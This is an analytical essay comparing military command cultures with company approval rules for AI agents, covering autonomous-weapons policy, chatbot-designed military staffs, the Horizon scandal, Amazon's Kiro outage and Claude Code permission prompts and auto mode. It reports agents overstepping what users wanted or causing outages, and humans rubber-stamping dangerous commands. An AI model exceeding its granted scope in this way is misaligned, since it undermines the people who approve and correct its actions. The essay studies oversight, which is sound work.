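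Suppose the Navy develops an uncrewed boat that attacks warships inside a marked area for six hours. Officials in Washington can study hundreds of test runs and decide whether the boat reliably tells a frigate from a ferry, but they can't know whether a fishing fleet will cross the area on a particular evening. The captain who launches the boat may know that, but can't repeat the tests. The two checks complement each other, provided that someone tells the captain what the tests found, which nobody did for the Patriot crews of 2003.

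The senior review also has large exceptions. It doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons, or operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack. Patriot and AEGIS fit the second exception well when they run in automatic mode. That exception makes sense because missile defence leaves so little time, but it puts the kind of system that destroyed the F-18 in 2003 outside the strictest American check.

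Outsiders also cannot tell how often the review has been used. According to Breaking Defense, officials said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet needed it. The 2023 rewrite added a working group and a flowchart to guide officials through the process, but later that year the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any reviews had taken place. Developers may avoid designs they expect officials to reject, or the exceptions may cover most of what they want to build.

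*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged to the auditors that weapons and other projects with AI don't always closely follow the Pentagon's broader guidelines for "responsible AI". The projects surveyed included systems for recognizing targets and for seeing through camouflage. A weapon that departs from a guideline isn't necessarily unsafe, but such departures mean that a central rule, like a doctrine manual, is weak evidence of what people do.

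### Keeping accountability inside the chain of command

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the American rules.

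The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A supplier that can refuse a use provides a kind of check, although a general could fairly object that nobody elected the supplier or put it in command. If the memorandum works as intended, almost everyone with the authority to refuse a use of AI will answer to the same chain of command.

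Some members of Congress want a larger role. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the "compressed" schedule for the rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies (DefenseScoop, 2026). By July, a Senate committee had approved its own rules (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's bill refers to human judgement without detailing what it would look like, but would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. The reporting rules may prove stronger than the reference to judgement, because Congress can check whether it has received a report, while almost any press of a button could be counted as judgement.

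### Software that chooses the target

An officer may now encounter AI well before anyone fires a weapon. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave a permanent budget line to the Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, and made it central to a plan to link the services' sensors and weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. Software that gathers sensor reports, assigns targets and determines when to strike is neither, but it could soon meet the definition in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The analysis recommends that the directive cover any agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction.

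A July 2026 commentary in Just Security proposes a more cautious approach, tightening the existing definitions rather than replacing them. It argues that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably, which can cause dangerous mistakes in deployment.

Neither proposal would close the gap that opens when software proposes a target and an officer approves it. A human has then selected the target, so the senior review doesn't apply, whether the officer studied the evidence for an hour or glanced at it for five seconds. The American rule depends on whether a person approves, and a person can approve at a checkpoint that isn't binding. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September 2026 hearing in Washington at which critics raised this problem of speed. Their warning is plausible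 but isn't a measurement. The military could check it by recording how long each approval takes and how often officers refuse.

The Pentagon is building AI agents into more of its work. Scale AI, which sells agent software, lists a project called Agent Network among the priorities of the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the services' drone efforts. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), officials issued guidance two months after the proposal and aim to have the command operating by October 2027. The command would centralize how the United States organizes its autonomous systems, but it could still let a lieutenant approve strikes.

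### China's doubts about its own officers

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party rather than to the state. Political commissars serve alongside commanders, and Kevin Pollpeter of the research organization CNA thinks their role has probably grown under Xi Jinping. Breaking Defense quotes him and other analysts in *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*, a 2024 article on whether China or the United States will make better use of military AI.

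With the slogan "Five Incapables", the PLA openly criticizes officers who cannot judge a situation, understand a superior's intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Mission command relies on officers who can do all five. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, takes the slogan as a sign that China's leaders will be reluctant to delegate.

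But according to Pollpeter, PLA texts on information technology strongly favour delegating authority to the lowest levels. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND, another think tank, finds that some Chinese military writers hope AI will help frontline commanders decide for themselves, but he can't tell whether the leadership listens to these writers. Such essays don't show that a Chinese battalion commander may depart from an order.

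According to Pollpeter, much PLA writing on AI describes it as a chief of staff. The commander gives the system requirements, the system generates options, and the commander picks one. This keeps a human in the loop with full formal authority, but the system would hold much of the real authority because it would choose which options the commander sees. Human staff might notice a missing option, but a commander who already doubts their competence may not ask, and subordinates who expect blame may not mention it.

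It is also unclear who would gain power from an AI chief of staff. Xi has purged senior generals and tolerated criticism of junior ones. A system that lets a regional headquarters run a campaign with little help would give more power to a general whom the Party may not trust either.

### Will commanders trust machines, subordinates or neither?

One prediction is that centralized forces will trust machines over subordinates, because leaders who think their lieutenants misunderstand orders may welcome software that does what headquarters configured it to do. A rival prediction, closer to Kaushal's view, is that leaders who hate to delegate will refuse to delegate to either people or machines. Both could be partly right, since a headquarters could rely on AI for its plans and still forbid any drone or lieutenant to act alone. To outsiders, this would look like strict human control even if the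 software had shaped nearly every decision.

The predictions about decentralized forces also conflict. Officers used to stating a purpose and leaving the method to someone else may find it natural to delegate to AI, though whether an agent can be treated like a subordinate is a separate question. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) argue that AI can help mission command directly. AI would condense field reports as they move up the chain of command and distil guidance for frontline units. They consider it a strength of mission command that people at different levels know different things.

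A more pessimistic prediction is that generals who can watch every platoon on a screen will start directing them. Kaushal admits that there is a "perfectly coherent argument" for an all-powerful theatre commander, whose forces could be quite lethal when everything goes right. According to The Strategy Bridge, American forces have already controlled platoons through detailed orders, in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Air Force also centralized control after errors in 2003 by withdrawing Patriot units' authority to fire.

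Enemy attacks may limit where a force can place human checks. Alexander Kott, formerly chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that a conventional command post survives for minutes on the front in Ukraine. A headquarters deep underground still needs links to its aircraft, ships and troops, and Chinese doctrine calls for breaking an opponent's links by jamming, hacking or bombing them. A force that routes every approval through headquarters therefore has to decide what its machines should do when they lose contact. They can stall while they wait for approval, or carry on without a human check just when conditions are most confusing.

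Theo Lipsky, an Army captain who teaches at West Point, worries in an essay for the Modern War Institute that an army that gives all its lieutenants the same AI model centralizes its thinking in that model, even if generals leave the lieutenants alone. Mission command is supposed to draw on subordinates' ingenuity as well as their speed, and officers who all consult the same model may stop supplying that ingenuity.

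In an invented example, ten battalion commanders face the same enemy feint, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling for it. On average one is deceived, and the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. If they all instead follow one model that misses feints only 5% of the time, the average falls to 0.5, but there is a 5% chance that all ten are deceived together. Real commanders are never that independent, because they attend the same schools and read the same manuals. Still, a shared model can make collective failure much more likely, even if it is more accurate than they are. Such a failure could lose a battle if the model misses a feint, but it hardly matters if the model is estimating when a battalion needs fuel, one of the uses Lipsky favours.

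Letting commanders disagree with the model would restore some independence, but Lipsky doubts they will disagree. An officer who would dismiss the idea that a human genius could see through all the confusion of war may believe that a machine can, and a young lieutenant may find it hard to contradict a machine with that reputation.

### Practice in Ukraine and Russia

In Ukraine, both sides now use drones for about 80% of strike missions. CSIS describes a typical mission as having a pilot for each drone, an operator watching sensor and jamming data, an engineer preparing the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The human check is local and labor-intensive, with three to six people for one small drone.

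Ukraine's software also developed from the bottom up. Its battlefield system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew as units asked for more. Russia is the standard modern example of detailed command, yet it has effectively shelved its twenty-year-old, top-down project for linking its forces, and its drone units have adopted civilian-made tools called Glaz and Groza. The American military professes mission command, but CSIS complains that its programmes start with a grand concept at the top and take years to reach the user. An army's command doctrine evidently doesn't determine how it acquires software.

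Russia has also gone furthest in letting a drone choose its own target, with the V2U. CSIS describes the V2U as fully autonomous but also says that nobody has fielded autonomy from start to finish, so it is unclear how independently the drone operates. Giving a drone this latitude fits the prediction that centralized armies will trust machines over subordinates. Jamming could explain it equally well, though, because a drone that depends on a pilot is useless once the enemy cuts the link. CSIS points to a different explanation, Russia's looser ethical and legal limits. Ukraine faces the same jamming and routinely uses automatic target recognition and navigation aids, but in a typical mission a commander still decides whether to attack.

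### Three chatbots assess a military staff

American planners have begun to imagine headquarters in which AI agents do much of the staff work. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a study for CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) compared three designs for replacing the traditional military staff, whose division into sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics dates from Napoleon's time. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history, and American and Chinese doctrine. The chatbots developed the designs from the ideas of three sociologists, listed the strengths and weaknesses of each design, and scored how well it would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of missile and other strikes, and an amphibious landing.

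The designs put people at different points in the staff's work. In the networked staff, a few specialists work with an agent for each function, such as intelligence or logistics, and review its output before it reaches the commander. In the relational staff, rival groups of agents each produce a whole plan, and a human, probably the commander, chooses among them. In the adaptive staff, a small team guides a planning agent, and other agents keep revising its plans as conditions change.

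| Design | Blockade | Strikes | Landing | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.23 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer conclude that the adaptive staff performed best overall, though the relational staff scored highest against a landing. They give the adaptive staff's overall score as 4.39, but its three scenario scores average 4.23, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong. The adaptive staff would still come first with 4.23, but by a smaller margin.

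These numbers measure what three chatbots wrote about imaginary staffs. Each design received 90 scores, or ten from each chatbot in each of three scenarios if the scores were evenly spread. The differences between designs are statistically significant, but that shows only that the chatbots' preferences were fairly consistent, because repeated scores from three chatbots are not equivalent to scores from 90 independent respondents. The chatbots had also helped to invent the designs they were scoring.

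About ten experienced officers attended each of three workshops, where they discussed the chatbots' output. The officers didn't work in any of the staffs, so none had to approve an agent's plan under pressure or explain a refusal to a superior. The study also didn't score a traditional staff, so its finding that smaller staffs produce more options faster than traditional ones isn't based on a direct comparison.

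Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative" and recommend years of experiments. They disclose on the study's summary page, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, that the Pentagon's AI office supported the work. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the study used. These ties don't make the experiments a bad idea, but someone with less at stake should run them.

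The study is more useful for describing how each design might fail. In the networked staff, reviewers check every function, but they could slow everything down. The relational staff depends on one person being experienced enough to ask good questions and choose well, and an enemy would try to kill, blackmail or deceive that person. The adaptive staff could wait too long for new information, or revise its plans so often that its commander can't trace where a recommendation came from.

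Jensen and Strohmeyer also see a reason to prefer the relational staff early in a blockade, even though it scored lower than the adaptive staff in that phase. They cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a human with discretion might notice a political signal that agents would miss. Scores for campaign performance may not reflect an officer's role in preventing a war.

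### "The machine said it was okay"

Officers at the U.S. Army War College have used a similar system in exercises. In a war game about the Pacific on 18 July 2025, instructors at first discouraged one team from using AI because of problems in earlier games. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. According to *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), the plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

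The officers belonged to an army that professes mission command, and they had the time, expertise and right to reject the plan. This is slight evidence against the idea that such an army's officers will naturally supervise AI well. But it is one remark in one game, with no team from a more centralized army for comparison, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

Their other example is more mixed. On 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation, so they evidently hadn't just copied it. However, they didn't bring up Taiwan and it didn't appear in the machine's output, which the instructor thought was an important omission. The machine worked from the students' papers and the scenario, which also left out Taiwan, so it couldn't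 serve as an independent check.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude more broadly that generative AI can't reason about events without precedent. The exercise only weakly supports this, because the students missed Taiwan too and GPT-4o is now far behind the leading models. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, also found that Donovan was poor at calculation and at reasoning about geography. Newer models may no longer have many of these faults, but officers may check a better model less carefully.

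People who disagree about AI staffs mostly agree about educating officers. In The Conversation (2025), Jensen argues that teaching officers how agents work, and even how to build them, matters more than the other reforms. Lipsky wants officers to learn to write plans without AI before they use it, and to prove regularly that they still can. He also wants the Army to borrow a method from George Marshall, who ran its Infantry School between the world wars and sent students into the field with bad maps. Today, instructors would give leaders an AI model that hallucinates and grade them on whether they notice that its description of the battlefield doesn't match what they see.

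## Which company structures resemble each command culture, and who approves an agent's work in them?

Few companies publish anything like a command doctrine, but their rules on who may change a live product show how much they delegate. Software companies are the closest comparison to armed forces because their engineers already give AI agents a lot of work, and researchers have studied how these companies' approval rules relate to failures.

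### A committee or a colleague

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to change how the website calculates delivery charges. At one company, she fills in a form and waits for the change advisory board, a committee that meets every Thursday to approve changes to live systems. Most of its members have never read the code. If the change costs money, she also needs a signature from someone senior enough, such as a team leader for up to £5,000 or a director for up to £100,000. This is close to detailed command, since the engineer has to wait for approval, as Sherman does at the river in the invented order.

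At another company, she belongs to a team that builds, releases and runs its own software. A colleague reviews the change the same morning, and the team runs automated tests and releases the new version to a few customers first. If the charges are wrong, the team gets the alert and reverses the change. Managers have told the team what the delivery page is for and what it may cost to run, and they let the team decide the rest. This resembles mission command, and as in mission command, the team must answer for the result.

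Software can enforce some of a team's limits, whereas a commander usually has to trust subordinates to keep to theirs. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey report from a research team at Google Cloud, gives the example of a check that blocks any change raising computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

At the centralized company, the board approves an agent's code change from a form, which the agent may also have written. At the decentralized company, a colleague reads the code. The colleague is more likely than the board to understand the change, but may also be the agent's most enthusiastic user and therefore less critical of its work.

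Rules such as the payment card industry's security standard also require many companies to separate duties, which means that someone other than a change's author must approve it. DORA argues that a colleague's review meets this requirement without a board's approval. When an agent writes the change, it's unclear who counts as the author. The employee who asked for the change can approve it alone if the agent is the author, but a second person must approve it if the employee is. Treating the employee as the author is safer, because an employee who wants a feature finished quickly isn't an independent check on the agent building it.

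### Where the comparison fails

Armies delegate partly because an enemy may cut their communications. Companies rarely face enemy action, and an engineer can usually reach a manager within minutes, which removes one of the strongest military arguments for delegation. The remaining argument is that a team knows its own software better than a committee does. A company under attack by criminal hackers is an exception, and may well need someone on the spot who can shut down a payment system without asking.

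An engineer who thinks a release is dangerous can also resign, unlike a lieutenant in the middle of a battle. A company that punishes people for refusing may therefore lose the people who would refuse. But resigning doesn't stop the release, and an engineer who needs the salary may keep quiet.

The most important difference is that engineers can undo many software changes, which makes review after the fact much more useful to a company than to a missile battery. How useful it is depends on how quickly the company can recover. In DORA's survey, the best-performing group typically restored service within an hour of a failure, while the worst took between a week and a month, so the same faulty change could be a nuisance at one company and a disaster at another. A relaxed rule for code may not suit an agent that sends email, because nobody can take back a sent email.

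### Do approval boards prevent failures?

DORA used its 2019 survey to test whether formal approval is associated with better results. Almost 1,000 people responded, mostly engineers and managers. The researchers advertised the survey through mailing lists and social media, starting with their own and their sponsors' contacts, and asked people to pass it on. They acknowledge that this probably limited the sample to organizations familiar with DevOps, a movement that brings together the people who write software and those who run it. Many people in that movement already disliked approval boards.

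Respondents reported their organization's performance on four measures: how often it released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly it restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. DORA sorted the respondents into four performance groups, with 12% in the lowest. Respondents whose organizations required a board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in that group.

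This sounds worse than it is. If half of the respondents had such a process (a share assumed for illustration), about 17% of those with it would be low performers, compared with 7% of those without it. Most companies with boards would still do better than the lowest group. Two of the four measures are about speed, so a board that meets once a week lowers a company's score even if it never approves a bad change.

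DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes, which matters more for oversight. One sentence in the report says earlier research found that heavy approval processes were "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures, but this is probably a slip. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by DORA researchers, found no correlation with failure rates, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

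DORA did find support for one explanation of why boards might not help. More approvals slow releases, so companies release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches are riskier. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of causing a fault. If a team releases 20 changes one at a time, about 2% of its releases fail. If it releases all 20 together, the release has about a 33% chance of failing, even though the engineers have made no more mistakes, and the team then has 20 changes to search for the cause. Boards may therefore catch some bad changes while the harm from batching hides this benefit in the averages. Agents would make the problem worse because they can prepare far more changes between one Thursday and the next.

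A survey taken at one time also can't show whether the approval boards or the failures came first. DORA observes that companies often respond to failures by adding approvals, which would make boards and failures go together even if boards did no harm. DORA's warning that extra approvals "will make things worse" is plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

In the survey, people who clearly understood their organization's approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. A company that prefers central control may therefore be able to improve by explaining its rules better, without changing who decides.

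The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed technology changes that financial firms made in 2019, which provided better evidence than a survey of opinions. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes reviewed, and at some firms the board hadn't rejected any, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021). The FCA doubted whether such boards were an effective check. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the FCA suggested they might work more like "flight control". In that role, a board can be useful by keeping changes from conflicting with each other, even if it doesn't judge whether each change is sound.

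A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is careless, though. Pinsent Masons reports that 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, so a board with perfect foresight would still have approved about 96% of them. Judging a board requires knowing whether the changes it rejected were worse than those it approved, which is hard to find out because nobody released the rejected ones. Boards that rejected nothing all year stopped no bad changes, but engineers may have prepared more carefully because they expected questions.

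This evidence still favours having some rules. The FCA found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* links effective change management to more reliable services, but finds no such link for sending every change to a board regardless of risk. This suggests that companies should save their reviewers' attention for risky changes. That applies at least as much to agents, whose work ranges from correcting a spelling mistake to deleting a database.

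DORA still bases its advice on approvals on the 2019 data, but its more recent research is about AI. Harvey (2025) reports in *DORA 2025* that AI helps teams deliver more software but often makes delivery less stable. Google Cloud (2025) adds that teams benefit when their systems are loosely coupled and they get feedback quickly, while teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes gain little or nothing. Perrow would have expected loose coupling to help. The result for teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes suggests that a company can't make up for a fragile system just by slowing down its approvals.

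### The branch and the central computer

The British Post Office shows what can happen when people at the bottom of a hierarchy see an error and can't dispute it. Postmasters, who run local branches under contract, had to use a central accounting system called Horizon from around 1999. For example, if Horizon recorded £2,500 in a branch that held £2,000 in cash, the Post Office would treat the missing £500 as a real loss and hold the postmaster liable. Faults in Horizon created some of these losses, so the missing money had never existed.

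The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) found that the Post Office always asserted that the losses shown by Horizon were real and that the system's data was "wholly reliable". As a result, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for illusory losses. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports around 1,000 convictions between 1999 and 2015, with 50 to 60 more people prosecuted but not convicted. The main compensation scheme for shortfalls had received 12,463 eligible claims when it closed on 31 January 2026, according to Post Office's *Over 12,400 eligible Horizon Shortfall Scheme claims received before scheme closure*.

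A postmaster could count the cash and know that something was wrong, which was information headquarters didn't have. But a postmaster couldn't look inside Horizon to find the fault, couldn't correct the balance, and risked prosecution by refusing to accept it. Postmasters therefore met only part of the information condition for a binding checkpoint, and they lacked the other conditions of having the power to stop the demand and the freedom to refuse it.

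Centralization was only part of the Post Office's failure. One postmaster with an unexplained shortfall might well have made a mistake, but only headquarters could see that many others had the same complaint. If it had taken the complaints seriously, it could have found the pattern sooner than any branch. RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reports that some senior people knew the early version of Horizon could make errors. Both they and the postmasters had relevant knowledge, yet the people who decided on prosecutions still acted as if the computer was right. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, concedes that the organization "did not listen to postmasters".

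It remains unsettled how far the Post Office's command culture explains this. The inquiry has examined institutional culture, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), but at the end of 2025 its chairman was still writing the account of who knew what and when. Horizon wasn't an AI agent, but the case is relevant to companies that let an agent keep the records they use to judge their staff. If an agent reports that a warehouse worker has lost stock, the worker needs to be able to call for a count of the shelves, and whoever settles the dispute needs to rely on that count rather than on the agent's records.

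### What an administrator can fix

A company can also build its approval rules into the agent's software, which divides authority over the agent's actions. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user to approve each action or run in "auto mode", in which an automated check allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes what an organization's administrators control.

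| Setting | What an administrator can do | What a user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mode in which a session starts | Choose one default for the whole organization | Switch to another mode during the session |
| Auto mode | Turn it off for everyone | Work in the modes that remain |
| Forbidden actions | Add actions that the automated check must never approve | Leave auto mode, or run the command personally |

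The rule in the last row forbids an action, but it binds only the automated check. An employee who wants to send code outside the company can still type the command. To stop the employee as well, the company has to restrict what the employee's account can reach, which it does in other systems.

Anthropic also makes some of these decisions by choosing the defaults. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. Enterprise customers kept the old default while their administrators reviewed the change, and in October Anthropic still said it would email them before switching them. A small firm that had never opened its settings therefore moved from approval in advance to automated checking without anyone at the firm having to agree, however strict or relaxed its hierarchy.

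*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies use these settings. Anthropic published the accounts and chose satisfied customers, so they are better evidence of how companies use the settings than of how safe that use is.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Its engineers follow a standard process in which an agent researches a task, challenges its own assumptions and writes the code. The agent stops for a human only when it can't find information it needs. Evan Magnussen, who manages the engineering platform, thinks it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without records of what the agents do. Garner has centralized the rules and the records, but gives agents a lot of freedom within them. An admiral who commands by negation also needs to know what subordinates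 are doing.

The payroll company Gusto routes its agents' connections to other tools through a central layer that restricts what the agents can do. Within those restrictions, its engineers use their own judgement. One of them, Chad Kunsman, uses auto mode for routine work but checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

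At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers wanted fewer interruptions, but the company considered skipping all permission checks too dangerous. Before auto mode, engineer Kai Zhou built a prototype in which a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Zhou now uses auto mode for coding but approves each action when the agent reviews a colleague's work. Magnussen has also stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people.

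All three companies mix the two command cultures. They set some limits centrally and let employees decide when to watch more closely. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the employee. For example, an engineer who forgets to leave auto mode before working on a live system accidentally removes a check.

### Amazon's rules after its outages

Amazon has confirmed that it tightened an approval rule after a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, briefly interrupted a service that customers use to track their spending. Four employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage by releasing code, as The Stack reports. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame and says the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave an engineer broader access than expected.

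The two accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. The Decoder, summarizing the Financial Times, reports that AWS gave AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default, but one engineer's authorization isn't much of a safeguard if that engineer has mistakenly been given access to systems that should require two people's approval.

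Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so approval comes from a colleague rather than a board, much as DORA recommends. In its public statement, Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the peer reviews each action or only the request for access. If the peer reviews only the request, an agent might take hundreds of actions on a single approval.

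A second set of reports concerned Amazon's shopping website, which had several outages in early March 2026. Some said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on changes made with AI, but Amazon denies this (Fortune, 2026). Such a rule would have been a clear example of a company returning to approval by rank. Amazon does confirm that in one outage, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company updated its internal guidance.

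In that incident, the AI's advice could reach the website only through a person, and the mistake still got through. A second reviewer would have helped only if they had checked a source other than the same outdated wiki.

Leaked documents suggest that Amazon also tightened its rules more generally. NDTV quotes one in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, announces "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site, covering about 335 systems. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, engineers working on these systems would need additional approvals for 90 days. The documents may be consistent with Amazon's denials, although Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, treats them as at odds. A rule based on a system's importance would apply to every change, whether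 or not an engineer used AI to make it. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one based on AI use, because a reviewer can see which system a change affects but may not be able to tell how much of it an AI wrote.

In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon's revised role guidelines put what engineers achieve for customers ahead of how heavily they rely on AI. The guidelines don't describe who approves a change, but they could still affect oversight, because an engineer who believes managers are counting how often she uses an agent has a reason to accept work she should reject.

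## What happens when a person must approve each action of an agent?

An engineer who approves every action of a coding agent makes it stop repeatedly and wait for a reply, much as Sherman's army would have had to stop at each river under the invented order. Permission prompts are the closest software equivalent of detailed command, but a commander writes the orders, while the user of a coding agent mostly answers requests that the agent has written.

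Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Nearly all permission prompts concern how to do the work, such as which command to run or which file to change. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user has formal authority over these steps, but the agent has most of the real authority.

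### One dangerous command in a long session

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people use their formal authority to approve or reject an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

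The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, below their overall rate. The testers and auto mode seem to have missed many of the same commands, so human approval added little for the commands that most needed a second check.

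Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many approval requests. If the dangerous prompt's position wasn't random, some of the drop could instead come from people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts. Fatigue can't be the main problem, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

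The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Engineers responsible for a live system may therefore refuse far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers refused, but they would have to refuse more than six times that share to match auto mode.

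Anthropic sells Claude Code and promotes auto mode as a way to let it work longer without interruption, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The 89% is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, but it suggests that few people approve actions that carefully.

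### Saying yes, and then turning the question off

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The experiment makes habit a likely explanation, though a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, just as it wouldn't for a company's change board.

Many users also set the agent to ask for approval less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions that can start almost any program on a computer. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The 5% and 43% could be shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of active users with a very broad rule could be as low as about 24%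 or as high as 48%.

The share of users with a rule of this kind was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

An example with invented numbers shows why people do this. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, and each prompt takes eight seconds to answer. The user then spends around 16 hours answering about 7,400 prompts to stop one dangerous command. Users notice the delay every day, but the benefit is rare and easy to overlook.

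A user who is tired of prompts may go straight from approving every command to letting the agent run without approval, without deciding what it must never do. Under mission command, however, a commander is supposed to judge competence and set limits before delegating. A company can accidentally cause users to skip these steps if it requires approval for everything but lets employees write their own exceptions. According to Anthropic, permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto toward bypassing the checks entirely before Gusto adopted auto mode.

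### A comparison of flagged sessions

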